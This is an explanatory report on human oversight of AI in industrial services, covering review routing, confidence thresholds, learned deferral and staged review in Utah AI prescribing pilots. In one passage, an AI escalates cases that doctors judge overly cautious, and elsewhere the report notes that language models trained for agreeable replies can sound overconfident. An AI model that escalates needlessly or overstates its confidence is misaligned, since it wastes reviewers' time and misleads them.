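# Human-centred AI and human-in-the-loop oversight in Industry 4.0 services

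## Human-centred AI in industrial services: the terms and the settings

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is an approach to designing AI systems that aims to combine high automation with high human control and to support people's skills and interests. In industry, the most common way to apply it is to have a reviewer, a person who checks, supervises or overrules the AI's output, whatever their job title. A quality inspector who re-examines a part rejected by a camera system is a reviewer, and so is a support agent who reads an AI-drafted reply before it goes to a customer. Both work in industrial services, which are services that rely on connected equipment or production data.

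### Industry 4.0 and the sale of services

Industry 4.0 is the networking of machines, sensors, data and software in production and in the services built on it. The name dates from Germany in 2011 and refers to a fourth industrial revolution. According to bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital change, steam engines replaced manual work from the end of the 18th century, electric assembly lines brought mass production at the start of the 20th, and computers began to control machines on factory floors in the late 1970s. The fourth revolution, in which computerised machines would communicate with one another, was planned before it happened. The trade magazine ETMM reports that Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German body that promotes the idea, defines it as "the intelligent networking of machines and processes in industry".

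Networked products let manufacturers sell services along with goods. A firm that once sold a compressor and heard nothing more until it broke can now monitor its temperature and vibration for years and sell the customer a repair before it fails. Researchers call this shift servitization, and the bundle of goods and services a product-service system. Nguyen, Lasa and Iriarte, in *Human-Centred Design in the context of Servitization in Industry 4.0*, trace the shift to customers who want a complete solution and to data that lets manufacturers offer one. They also describe a "service paradox", in which a manufacturer adds services but never makes a profitable business of them, and cite research in which manufacturers that had moved into services ran a higher internal risk of bankruptcy than those that had not. They attribute part of the problem to design methods that start from the structure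 of the product and leave out what the service has to do.

Service design is the discipline that fills this gap. It plans a service as a sequence of events that involves people, equipment and information, including the parts a customer never sees. In a maintenance contract for the compressor, it covers the steps from the sensor reading to the technician's visit and the invoice. It also defines roles, such as whether the manufacturer's analyst may order a shutdown or only the customer's shift leader, and handovers, such as what the night analyst passes on to the technician who drives out in the morning. The plan for recovery from failure settles who tells the customer and who pays if a false warning stops the line.

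An AI that reads the sensor data takes over one step, but it also changes the rest of the service. Someone now has to check its output, which adds a new role, a new handover and a new way for the service to fail. A firm that buys the AI as software and leaves the rest of the service as it was has still made a choice about human oversight, if only by default.

### Industry 5.0 and the trouble with "human-centred"

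In 2021, ten years after Germany launched Industry 4.0, the European Commission wrote in its policy brief *Industry 5.0* that Industry 4.0 had come to focus less on its original principles of social fairness and sustainability and more on digital technology for efficient, flexible production. To correct this, it proposed Industry 5.0, which adds three aims: human-centricity, sustainability and resilience. Human-centricity means that a firm starts from workers' needs and asks what technology can do for them, rather than starting from the technology and retraining workers to fit it. The Commission presents Industry 5.0 as a complement to Industry 4.0, not a successor, and the machines and networks are the same.

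Researchers dispute whether the correction was fair. Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered AI for Industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)*, cite an earlier search for Industry 4.0 and human factors that found 4,885 studies, of which 4,849 dealt with technical factors and 36 with human ones. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, responds that the German debate addressed the design of work from the outset, with the metalworkers' union taking part. Both can be right, since the count covers research papers and Hirsch-Kreinsen is describing a policy process in which he took part. He does see a difference in starting point, in that Industry 4.0 begins with the technology and loosely adapts work to it, while Industry 5.0 holds human-centred work fixed and requires the technology to adapt.

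He also calls the aims of Industry 5.0 broad and unspecific, and finds that companies have so far taken little part in the discussion. The Commission's work also appears to be at an early stage. Its web page, *Industry 5.0*, lists a network of more than 350 members, which the Commission launched in November 2023, and a tool for firms to assess themselves against the three aims. The tool was still a prototype in March 2026.

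A firm that wanted to assess itself would first need to know what "human-centred" means, and the literature is of limited help. Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026), in *Defining Human-centredness*, searched the research database Scopus and got more than 14,000 hits for the term in connection with Industry 4.0 or 5.0. They narrowed the search to papers with some form of "define" within ten words of the term, which left 96, and reviewed 72 of those. Sixty of the 72, or 83%, gave no definition, even though they had been picked as likely to define the term. (The results section reports twelve papers with a definition, but the conclusion reports ten.) The search would have missed papers that explain the term with a phrase such as "refers to", so the count does not show that the thousands of other papers left it unexplained.

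The definitions the review found differ on points that matter for oversight. One of the five for human-centred AI requires that people keep control over the system. Another requires tools that are more intuitive and empathetic, which a friendly chatbot could satisfy with nobody in control of it. A third ties the term to the United Nations' development goals. Mattsson and colleagues' own definition is an approach to implementing technology "where human capabilities are supported or enhanced", backed by usability analysis, repeated design and evaluation, and ethical considerations. It is easier to apply than most, but it omits human control.

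### Automation and control as two dimensions

The version of human-centred AI that puts control at the centre comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 and that engineers have used ever since. It runs from full human control to full automation:

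| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves |
| 6 | Leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
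| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person |

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on two separate axes. He thinks diagrams that place them on a single scale have led designers to assume, mistakenly, that more automation must mean less human control. A mousetrap is low on both axes. A piano gives its player full control and automates nothing. An airbag is highly automated and rightly leaves the driver no control, because there is no time for the driver to act. Shneiderman wants most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both. His everyday example is a phone camera, which sets focus and exposure by itself while its user frames the picture, sees the result in advance and can tap to change the point of focus.

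His most detailed case is a pump that gives pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. Sensors and software could choose the dose, which would increase only automation. A hand trigger for the patient increases only human control, and needs a lock of some six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In the design he prefers, which combines the two, the patient squeezes the trigger, software trained on patient data chooses a safe dose, the patient can find out why there is a limit, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps for faults. This arrangement is close to an industrial service that monitors compressors.

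Shneiderman argues against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor for the angle of the nose and which the designers left out of the pilots' manual. Human control is excessive when it lets people make fatal mistakes. Aircraft designers prevent some of these mistakes with interlocks, such as one that blocks reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects the ground.

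Shneiderman's argument is most convincing where person and machine control different things, as with the camera. Many industrial cases, however, come down to a single decision, such as whether a part ships. If the AI and the inspector disagree, one of them prevails, and the old scale describes that choice quite well. A designer can still add human control elsewhere, for example by letting the inspector set how strict the system is or recall a batch. Shneiderman, who also proposes independent bodies to oversee such systems, grants that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, calling a design "high on both" is a designer's judgement. He leaves two further difficulties open: the loss of skills that people need when automation fails, and the strain of staying alert when there is little to do.

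### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawmakers more often use a cruder distinction. A human in the loop must act on a case before the AI's output takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the AI act by itself and can step in. Level 5 of the old scale puts a human in the loop. Level 6, which gives the person limited time to veto, puts a human on the loop, and so does level 7, provided the person can still undo what the computer has done.

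If the reviewer does nothing, a case waits when the human is in the loop, but the AI's action goes through when the human is on the loop. A distracted reviewer therefore causes a queue in the first arrangement and lets errors through in the second. A firm with more cases than its reviewers can handle will face steady pressure to move from the first to the second. The same service can use both, with small refunds going out under supervision and large ones waiting for approval.

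The labels describe who acts, but not necessarily who decides. Passalacqua and colleagues tested two designs for the last station on a snowshoe assembly line, where a worker sorts good pairs from faulty ones. In version A, the AI was always right and its decision was final; the worker read the screen and put the snowshoe on the side it indicated. In version B, the AI was right 83% of the time and the worker made the final decision. The worker in version A handles every snowshoe but decides nothing, so it would be odd to call this oversight.

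The pilot study compared both versions with unaided checking. Each participant sorted 30 snowshoes, six of them faulty. Both versions made people faster and more accurate, with no difference between the two, but people felt more autonomous and more motivated with version B. The paper recommends version B, but the evidence is thin because only nine engineering students took part, spread over three conditions. That is too few to rule out a large difference in errors. The two versions also differed both in how reliable the AI was and in who decided. The study therefore cannot show what happens when an unreliable AI makes the final decision, which is the case a factory would worry about.

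### Four services

In every industrial service, the AI can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The consequences of each error, and what the reviewer can do about it, vary a good deal.

In visual inspection, the AI classifies the part in an image as sound or faulty, often with a score and a mark around the suspect area. The reviewer confirms or overrules this result, usually within seconds and with the part in reach. A miss sends a faulty part to a customer, which means a return for a snowshoe but may mean a recall or an injury for a brake component. A false alarm leads to a second look, or to a good part being scrapped if nobody checks it. Passalacqua and colleagues also worked on the inspection of aircraft engine parts such as discs and fan blades. Earlier attempts to automate this work had failed because the machine's diagnoses did not match the inspectors', so the project leaders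 studied in detail how inspectors examine parts.

In predictive maintenance, the AI uses vibration, temperature or current data to estimate how likely a machine is to fail, or how long it has left. A person, typically a maintenance planner, decides whether and when to stop the machine and which parts to order. If the AI misses a fault, the machine breaks down in the middle of a shift, sometimes damaging connected parts. A false alarm leads to a planned stop to replace a healthy bearing, with some risk that the technicians introduce a fault while they have the machine open. Once they have replaced the bearing, it can be hard to find out whether the warning was right.

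In remote monitoring, operators in a control centre follow lifts, turbines or pumps at many sites in real time, and the AI raises an alarm when something leaves its normal range. The operator can dismiss the alarm, adjust the equipment remotely, call the site or shut the machine down. A missed fault goes on developing, perhaps for hours, with nobody on site to hear or smell it. A false alarm can cause an unnecessary shutdown or send a technician on a wasted journey. It also takes attention away from the other sites, and operators who have dismissed many false alarms will be slower to believe the next alarm.

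In customer and order support, the system's output is text or an action, such as an answer about an error code, a choice of spare part or a new delivery date. The reviewer either reads the draft before it goes out or takes over the conversation. A miss is a wrong answer that nobody stops, so the customer may fit the wrong part or restart a machine that should have stayed off. A false alarm is a correct answer that the system holds back for a person to check, which takes up the agent's time and keeps the customer waiting.

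A missed fault generally costs more than a false alarm, which tempts firms to make the AI as sensitive as they can. But when faults are rare, even a system that most people would call accurate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 20 parts in 10,000 are faulty, and that an inspection system catches 95% of the faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. It will flag 19 faulty parts and about 200 good ones, so the reviewer will see more than ten false alarms for every real fault.

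### What the machines can do in late 2026

The AI in these services has improved quickly and has begun to handle parts as well as judge them. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, running DeepMind's models, worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers without human help, succeeding 96% of the time.

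This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. If the figure holds for each bracket, one in 25 goes wrong, and someone has to notice and correct it. Success also depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the same model's results in DeepMind's tests: 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks. Service designers have to plan for both rapid improvement and uneven performance across tasks.

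### Four conditions for effective oversight

As long as some errors remain, it matters whether the person assigned to catch them can do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who work in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person can serve that purpose only if four conditions hold.

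The first requirement is causal power, which means that the person must be able to change the system or its effects. A working stop button on a factory robot provides this power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken one a "pseudo-option", and they put workplaces where others routinely ignore the reviewer's decisions in the same category. The worker in version A of the snowshoe station has no causal power over the verdict. This did no harm in the pilot, but only because the AI there was never wrong.

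The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation. A reviewer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it, but does not need perfect knowledge. For example, a control-room operator can see that a pump is overheating without knowing how the model works, but does need to know that the reading is live and that closing a certain valve will help. One thing that undermines this condition is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what the machine does not flag.

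The authors use "self-control" to mean that a person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion removes this ability, and the job itself can too. Their example is overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Since any normal person would fail in that job, whoever designed it is at fault.

The fourth condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests. Reviewers can fail this condition through bad faith, but conflicting roles are probably a more common cause. For example, a shift leader who can stop the line but whose bonus depends on output has a reason to see a borderline alarm as false.

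On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who had no working means to intervene, or who could not have known that anything was wrong, was therefore not responsible for the error, even if the employer wrote that responsibility into the job description.

The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough for a given job, which is a real gap for a firm that wants to know whether its own arrangement is adequate. A single measure can also strengthen one condition and weaken another. If a firm requires inspectors to file a report each time they overrule the AI, they may be more attentive because they know they will have to explain their decisions. They may also notice an error but pass the part anyway to avoid filing the report.

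## Which cases are sent to a person

A reviewer who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions can still correct only the cases that reach them. A routing rule decides which cases the AI settles alone and which go to a reviewer. A firm can send every case, a random sample, the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, or the cases where the AI has a low confidence score. A newer method, learned deferral, also predicts whether the reviewer would do better than the AI. To compare these rules, a firm has to know how many errors remain after the AI and the reviewer have finished. People often get this number wrong because they forget that reviewers also introduce errors.

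### How many errors remain

Suppose an AI settles N cases and gets E of them wrong. The routing rule sends n cases to reviewers, and e of those are wrong. The other E − e errors stay, since nobody looks at them. Reviewers correct a share c of the wrong outputs put before them, which is their catch rate, so (1 − c)e errors survive review. They also wrongly change a share f of the n − e correct outputs they see, which is their false overturn rate, and this adds f(n − e) new errors. The sum simplifies to:

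errors remaining = E − ce + f(n − e)

Dividing by N gives the residual error rate, the share of all cases that are still wrong at the end.

In a hypothetical example, an AI settles 10,000 cases and makes 300 errors, and a rule sends reviewers 1,000 of the cases, including 180 of the errors. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs, they correct 144 errors and introduce about 16, leaving about 172. If they catch only 40% with the same overturn rate, about 244 remain. If they catch 80% but overturn 20% of the correct outputs, they introduce 164 errors and leave 320, which is worse than the 300 without review.

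Review reduces the number of errors only if ce is greater than f(n − e), or in other words if

c / f > (n − e) / e

In the example, the right-hand side is 820/180, or about 4.6. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors break even at a false overturn rate of 17.6%, and those who catch 40% break even at 8.8%.

The condition depends on the AI as well as on the reviewers. Suppose a better model cuts the errors to 30, of which 18 are among the 1,000 cases under review. The same reviewers, who still correct 80% of wrong outputs and spoil 2% of correct ones, now fix about 14 errors and introduce about 20, because the cases they review contain fewer wrong outputs and more correct ones. A firm that upgrades its AI but keeps the old review arrangement may therefore be adding errors without knowing it. It can find out only by measuring both rates, which takes some care and is the subject of a later section.

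The formula also counts all errors equally, although some inspection errors are more serious than others. In the earlier example of 20 faulty parts in 10,000, the AI rejected 19 faulty parts and about 200 good ones, and let one faulty part through. If reviewers check the rejects with a catch rate of 80% and a false overturn rate of 20%, they recover about 160 good parts but release about four faulty ones. Total errors fall from about 200 to about 45, but the number of faulty parts that reach customers rises from one to about five, which is a bad trade for brake components. Weighting each kind of error by how serious it is before adding them up corrects this.

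### Everything, a sample, or the cases with most at stake

Reviewing every case sounds like the safest rule. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 cases and keeps the reviewers' rates at 80% and 2% throughout.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Review a random tenth | 1,000 | 30 | about 295 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 300 | 254 |
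| Review the 1,000 cases holding 180 errors | 1,000 | 180 | about 172 |

Reviewing every output takes ten times the work of the targeted rule and leaves more errors, because reviewers introduce errors into 194 of the 9,700 correct outputs. The table's figures for full review are also optimistic, since they assume reviewers stay as alert over 10,000 cases as over 1,000. Full review still makes sense where each error has serious consequences, or where a firm does not yet know what kinds of error its AI makes.

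Reviewing a random sample of cases is useful for measuring errors, but it hardly reduces them. Because the cases are chosen regardless of what the AI or anyone else expects, the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate of the whole stream, including kinds of error that nobody had thought of. The other selective rules cannot provide this estimate because they select only cases where somebody already expected trouble.

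Review by stakes sends a person the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, whatever the AI's confidence. For example, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which grants companies temporary exemptions from state rules, let a company called Legion use an AI to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. A support desk for industrial equipment could similarly send a person any message that mentions smoke or an injury, or that asks how to restart a machine after a safety trip.

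Such rules are easy to explain and audit, but they work only if someone has foreseen the danger and the AI recognises it in the case at hand. They may catch few errors, since a high-stakes case can be easy to decide, but the review is still worthwhile because those errors would be serious.

### Chow's rule

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that the output is right. The simplest way to use the score is to choose a threshold and send every case below it to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the question of where to put the threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases a classifier leaves undecided.

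Chow's rule is to hand a case over when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of review. If s is the confidence score, L the cost of a wrong output and r the cost of a review, the AI should hand over when

(1 − s) × L > r, which is the same as s < 1 − r/L

Suppose it costs €4 for a person to check an order for a spare part (s) and €200 to correct a wrong order (L). The confidence threshold below which an order goes to a person is then 98%. If a wrong answer could wreck a €20,000 machine, the threshold rises to 99.98% and practically every case goes to a person. Review by stakes is in this sense a special case of Chow's rule, in which L is so large that s no longer matters.

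The rule treats the cost of a review as constant, and that cost has to include the reviewer's mistakes. If the agent who checks spare-part orders is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs €4 plus 5% of €200, or €14, and the threshold drops to 93%. Few firms know their reviewers' error rate. A firm that sets its threshold as if reviewers were never wrong will send them too many cases.

Instead of estimating costs, some firms send a fixed share of cases to a person, such as the 10% in which the AI is least confident. Mozannar and Sontag describe this as a related framework, selective classification, which limits how often the model may decline a case. A fixed share keeps the workload steady, which makes shifts easier to plan. But the share sent to a person stays at 10% even on a day when the AI is getting a third of its cases wrong.

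### Calibration and confident errors

Chow's rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs it scores at 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. To check this, engineers take cases with known answers, group them by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. If the model is right only 80% of the time when its score is 95%, they can fit a correction that maps the raw scores to the observed rates. Without such a correction, outputs that score 98%, the spare-parts desk's threshold, could be right far less often than that.

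Routing requires scores that are calibrated and that also rank wrong outputs below right ones. A model that is right in 97% of cases and gives every case a score of 97% is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because no threshold separates its wrong outputs from its right ones. In the worked example, the scores rank outputs moderately well, with an error rate of 18% among the cases that go to reviewers and about 1.3% among the rest.

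That 1.3% still comes to 120 of the 300 errors, and no reviewer sees them. Some are unavoidable, since one in a hundred outputs with a calibrated score of 99% is wrong, and thousands of cases may have that score. Others occur when a case contains something the model's training did not cover. For example, an inspection model trained on scratches and dents can give a high score for "sound" to a casting with a kind of crack that was not in its training data, because the casting has neither. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, cite earlier research on how hard it is for a model to learn what it does not know, particularly in rare cases.

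Sending only low-confidence cases to a person cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence, and lowering costs or hiring better reviewers will not help. A firm that uses a threshold therefore also needs people to review a random sample of the cases above it. They will correct few of the errors, but they might notice a new kind of crack.

### Drift in sensors and products

A threshold can become wrong within a few months, even if the model hasn't changed, because the incoming data no longer resembles the data engineers used to set the threshold. Engineers call this drift. It can happen when a camera lens gathers dust, a technician mounts a vibration sensor slightly differently after a repair, or a supplier changes an alloy so that good parts reflect more light.

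In the more visible kind, confidence scores fall because the images differ from the model's training data. More cases drop below the threshold, and the reviewers' queue doubles within a shift. The longer queue is a nuisance, but the danger is that a manager may lower the threshold to clear it just when the AI has become less reliable.

Confidence scores can also stay high while accuracy falls. If the new alloy hides hairline cracks, the model will keep classifying cracked parts as sound with the same confidence. The queue does not grow, and the dashboard looks normal until customers start returning parts. A firm can detect the problem only by comparing the model's classifications with known answers from a random sample, a later test on the line or the returns themselves. It should therefore recheck calibration after every planned change, such as a new product variant or a replaced camera,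 rather than wait for the queue to grow. Separate thresholds for each product are better than one for the whole plant, provided that each product has enough cases with known answers to set one.

### How far a language model's confidence can be used

In customer and order support, the AI is usually a language model, often working as an agent that looks up records and takes actions over several steps. It has no single built-in score for whether a reply is right, so engineers can instead use the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, ask it how confident it is, or run it several times and check whether the answers agree.

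None of these signals directly measures how likely an answer is to be correct. Word probabilities reflect how likely a particular phrasing is, and a correct answer may have many phrasings. A stated confidence is generated text, and training a model to give agreeable replies can make it sound more confident than its past accuracy warrants. Comparing answers across runs exposes guesses, but it misses the error if every run draws the same wrong conclusion from an out-of-date parts catalogue.

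Errors also compound when an agent works through many steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task is right only about 82% of the time. The last step may still get a high score if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

These scores can still help rank cases of one kind, such as replies about delivery dates, once the firm has checked on its own past cases that low scores go with wrong answers. They are not reliable enough to use as probabilities in Chow's rule or to compare across different kinds of task. It is often better to route cases using facts from outside the model, such as whether the order number exists, whether the part fits the machine's serial number, or whether a refund exceeds a set amount.

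Another Utah pilot gives some idea of how well an AI can pick the cases that need a person. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has processed renewals for about 190 common medicines. It either recommends renewal or escalates the request, meaning that it transfers the live case to a person. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor checks every request, escalated or not. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% because of case features such as a need for new lab work. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

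In every 100 requests, the doctors thought that about 26 needed a person, and the AI had escalated about 19 of those, or three quarters. It also escalated about nine that it could have settled alone. Doctronic has a more favourable figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. On that count, the AI escalated about nine in ten of the requests that needed a person. But the second review could only improve the AI's figure, since the report doesn't describe one for the renewals the first doctor accepted. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

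Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but TechTarget quotes the state's AI office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The break-even condition suggests that the office's position is stronger. An unnecessary escalation takes a doctor's time but rarely causes an error, while adjusting the system to prevent it may also let through a case that needed a doctor.

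### Learning to defer

Low confidence is a good reason to hand over a case only if the person is likely to do better. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Because the model is unsure about those cases, Chow's rule sends them to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the model's answer. Conversely, a doctor may know some disease so well that the model should hand over even cases about which it is fairly confident.

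The older training objective adds a fixed penalty each time the model passes on a case. Madras and colleagues' method, learning to defer, replaces this penalty with the reviewer's actual loss on that case. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, so Chow's setting assumes that all cases are equally hard for people. This is rarely true in inspection, where some flaws are obvious to the touch but invisible to a camera, and others are the reverse.

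Under Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule, when all errors cost the same and review is free, the system should defer to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If review has a cost, the system should defer when the expert's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of review. For cases that an inspector gets right 95% of the time and the model 90%, with an error costing €200, asking the inspector is worthwhile if the review costs less than €10.

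Neither probability is known in advance, so the system has to learn them from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding one output to the classifier. An inspection model would then have three outputs, "sound", "faulty" and "defer". The training data include each past part's true condition and the inspector's verdict. Training always raises the score of the true condition, and also raises the score of "defer" if the inspector was right. In use, the model chooses the output with the highest score. Suppose a part has a 70% chance of being sound and the inspector would be right about such parts 90% of the time. With enough data, the scores settle at 0.37 for "sound", 0.16 for "faulty" and 0.47 for "defer", so the part goes to the inspector.

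Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can work better than training the classifier first and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the inspector's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the cases fall into two groups and a simple model can draw only one straight line to separate the classes. If the model is trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and classifies neither well. The expert is perfect on the larger group, so a model trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group well and leave the rest to the expert. This model would look poor on its own but is excellent in combination with the expert, so a firm that buys an inspection system on its stand-alone accuracy would reject it.

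Their loss function has been proven to lead to the ideal rule, but the proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that the guarantee can fail for limited models, even when they can represent a perfect division of labour. Researchers have since worked on loss functions with guarantees in both cases.

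Newer work also no longer assumes a single, unchanging expert who is always available. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts, each with its own cost, who may be people or other models. This suits cases like the pigment-free melanoma, or a weld that neither the camera nor the inspector can judge, which the system can send for an X-ray. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with congested experts, for whom each additional case means a longer wait. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) covers learning to correct an expert's answer after requesting it. Whatever the effect on accuracy, a service that adopted this method would make its reviewer an adviser whose answers the system could change.

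The main obstacle for an industrial firm is data. Learned deferral needs reviewers' verdicts on cases where the truth is known, and those cases must be of every kind, including the kinds that the present rule never sends to anyone. Madras and colleagues tested their method on "semi-synthetic" data with simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels for everyday images, but their experts for chest X-rays were synthetic. These experiments show that the method can exploit a difference between people and models where one exists. They are weak evidence of how large that difference is on a production line, or how long it lasts after an inspector changes jobs.

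### Review that loosens in stages

A firm with a new AI has neither calibrated scores nor a record of its reviewers' accuracy. It can begin by having people review every case, then relax the review as results come in. Utah's acne pilot, whose terms are public, is a recent example. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

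In the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks and covers the first 100 patients, doctors approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second, which lasts at least eight weeks and covers up to 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor checks all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly checks, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own announcement, describes a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

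Only the first stage has a human in the loop. In the second stage, a patient may use the wrong cream for days before a doctor sees the case, so the review protects later patients more than that patient. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but an AI that can shut down a turbine would need a much longer first stage.

A hundred cases are enough to reveal a major fault. If the AI mishandles one patient in 20, there is an over 99% chance that the first 100 cases will include at least one such patient. A hundred cases are much less reliable for judging whether the AI meets the target. Counting one prescription per patient, an AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would still reach 95 out of 100 about three times in ten. One with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from before the launch, would fall short about one time in five. Legion's pilot has a stricter schedule, in which doctors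 check the first 250 requests beforehand, with a target above 98%, and the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target above 99%.

These checks will mostly miss rare harms. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and about a 40% chance among the 500 in the second stage. If none of those 500 has the reaction, doctors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. Sampling adds little here. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 100 cases. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the doctors would expect to find six errors in the sample instead of three, but they would find six or more in about one month in 12 even if the rate had not changed.

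The two review stages can be over in 12 weeks, so they may also miss harms that develop slowly. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, it warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment "for months or years". Similarly, if a predictive-maintenance system advises slightly too long an interval between oil changes, every planner may agree with it for a year before the bearings begin to wear out.

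Agreement is also a limited test of correctness. The reviewing doctors in the Doctronic pilot judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. The ACP, an American association of physicians, wrote to the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Doctors who tend to accept what the AI proposes will produce a high agreement rate whether or not the AI is right.

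A factory that copied the schedule should end the first stage after a set number of faults rather than a set number of parts. If 20 parts in 10,000 are faulty, there is about an 82% chance that the first 100 contain no faulty part. The AI and the inspectors could then agree on all 100 without anyone learning whether the AI can detect a fault. A firm with very few faults may have to plant some.

The gates in such a schedule can hold a system back. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. But passing the gates doesn't show that a system is still reliable if it has changed since the doctors reviewed it. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, who warns of "scope creep": once a buyer has accepted an AI, its vendor may alter it substantially with less scrutiny than at the start. In a factory, the change may come from the vendor's new model or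 the firm's own new product line. Either is a good reason to return to full review, because the old agreement rate was measured on a different system.

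## What the reviewer is shown, and why wrong outputs get accepted

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the result depends on the two rates in the formula above, the catch rate and the false overturn rate. Both vary with the reviewer and with what the screen shows. An inspector may pass a circuit board when the screen shows only a score, but reject the same board when a coloured patch highlights an empty socket.

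### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make an error of commission, such as scrapping a sound casting because the AI flagged it as cracked, or an error of omission, such as missing a crack that the AI did not flag. Both lower the catch rate. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research that traces automation bias to how people divide their attention. They are most likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about.

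Anchoring is the related tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It is easiest to see in estimates, where a reviewer can move part of the way towards the AI. Suppose a maintenance planner would have given a bearing another 60 days, sees that the AI gives it 20, and settles on 40. Researchers measure the shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

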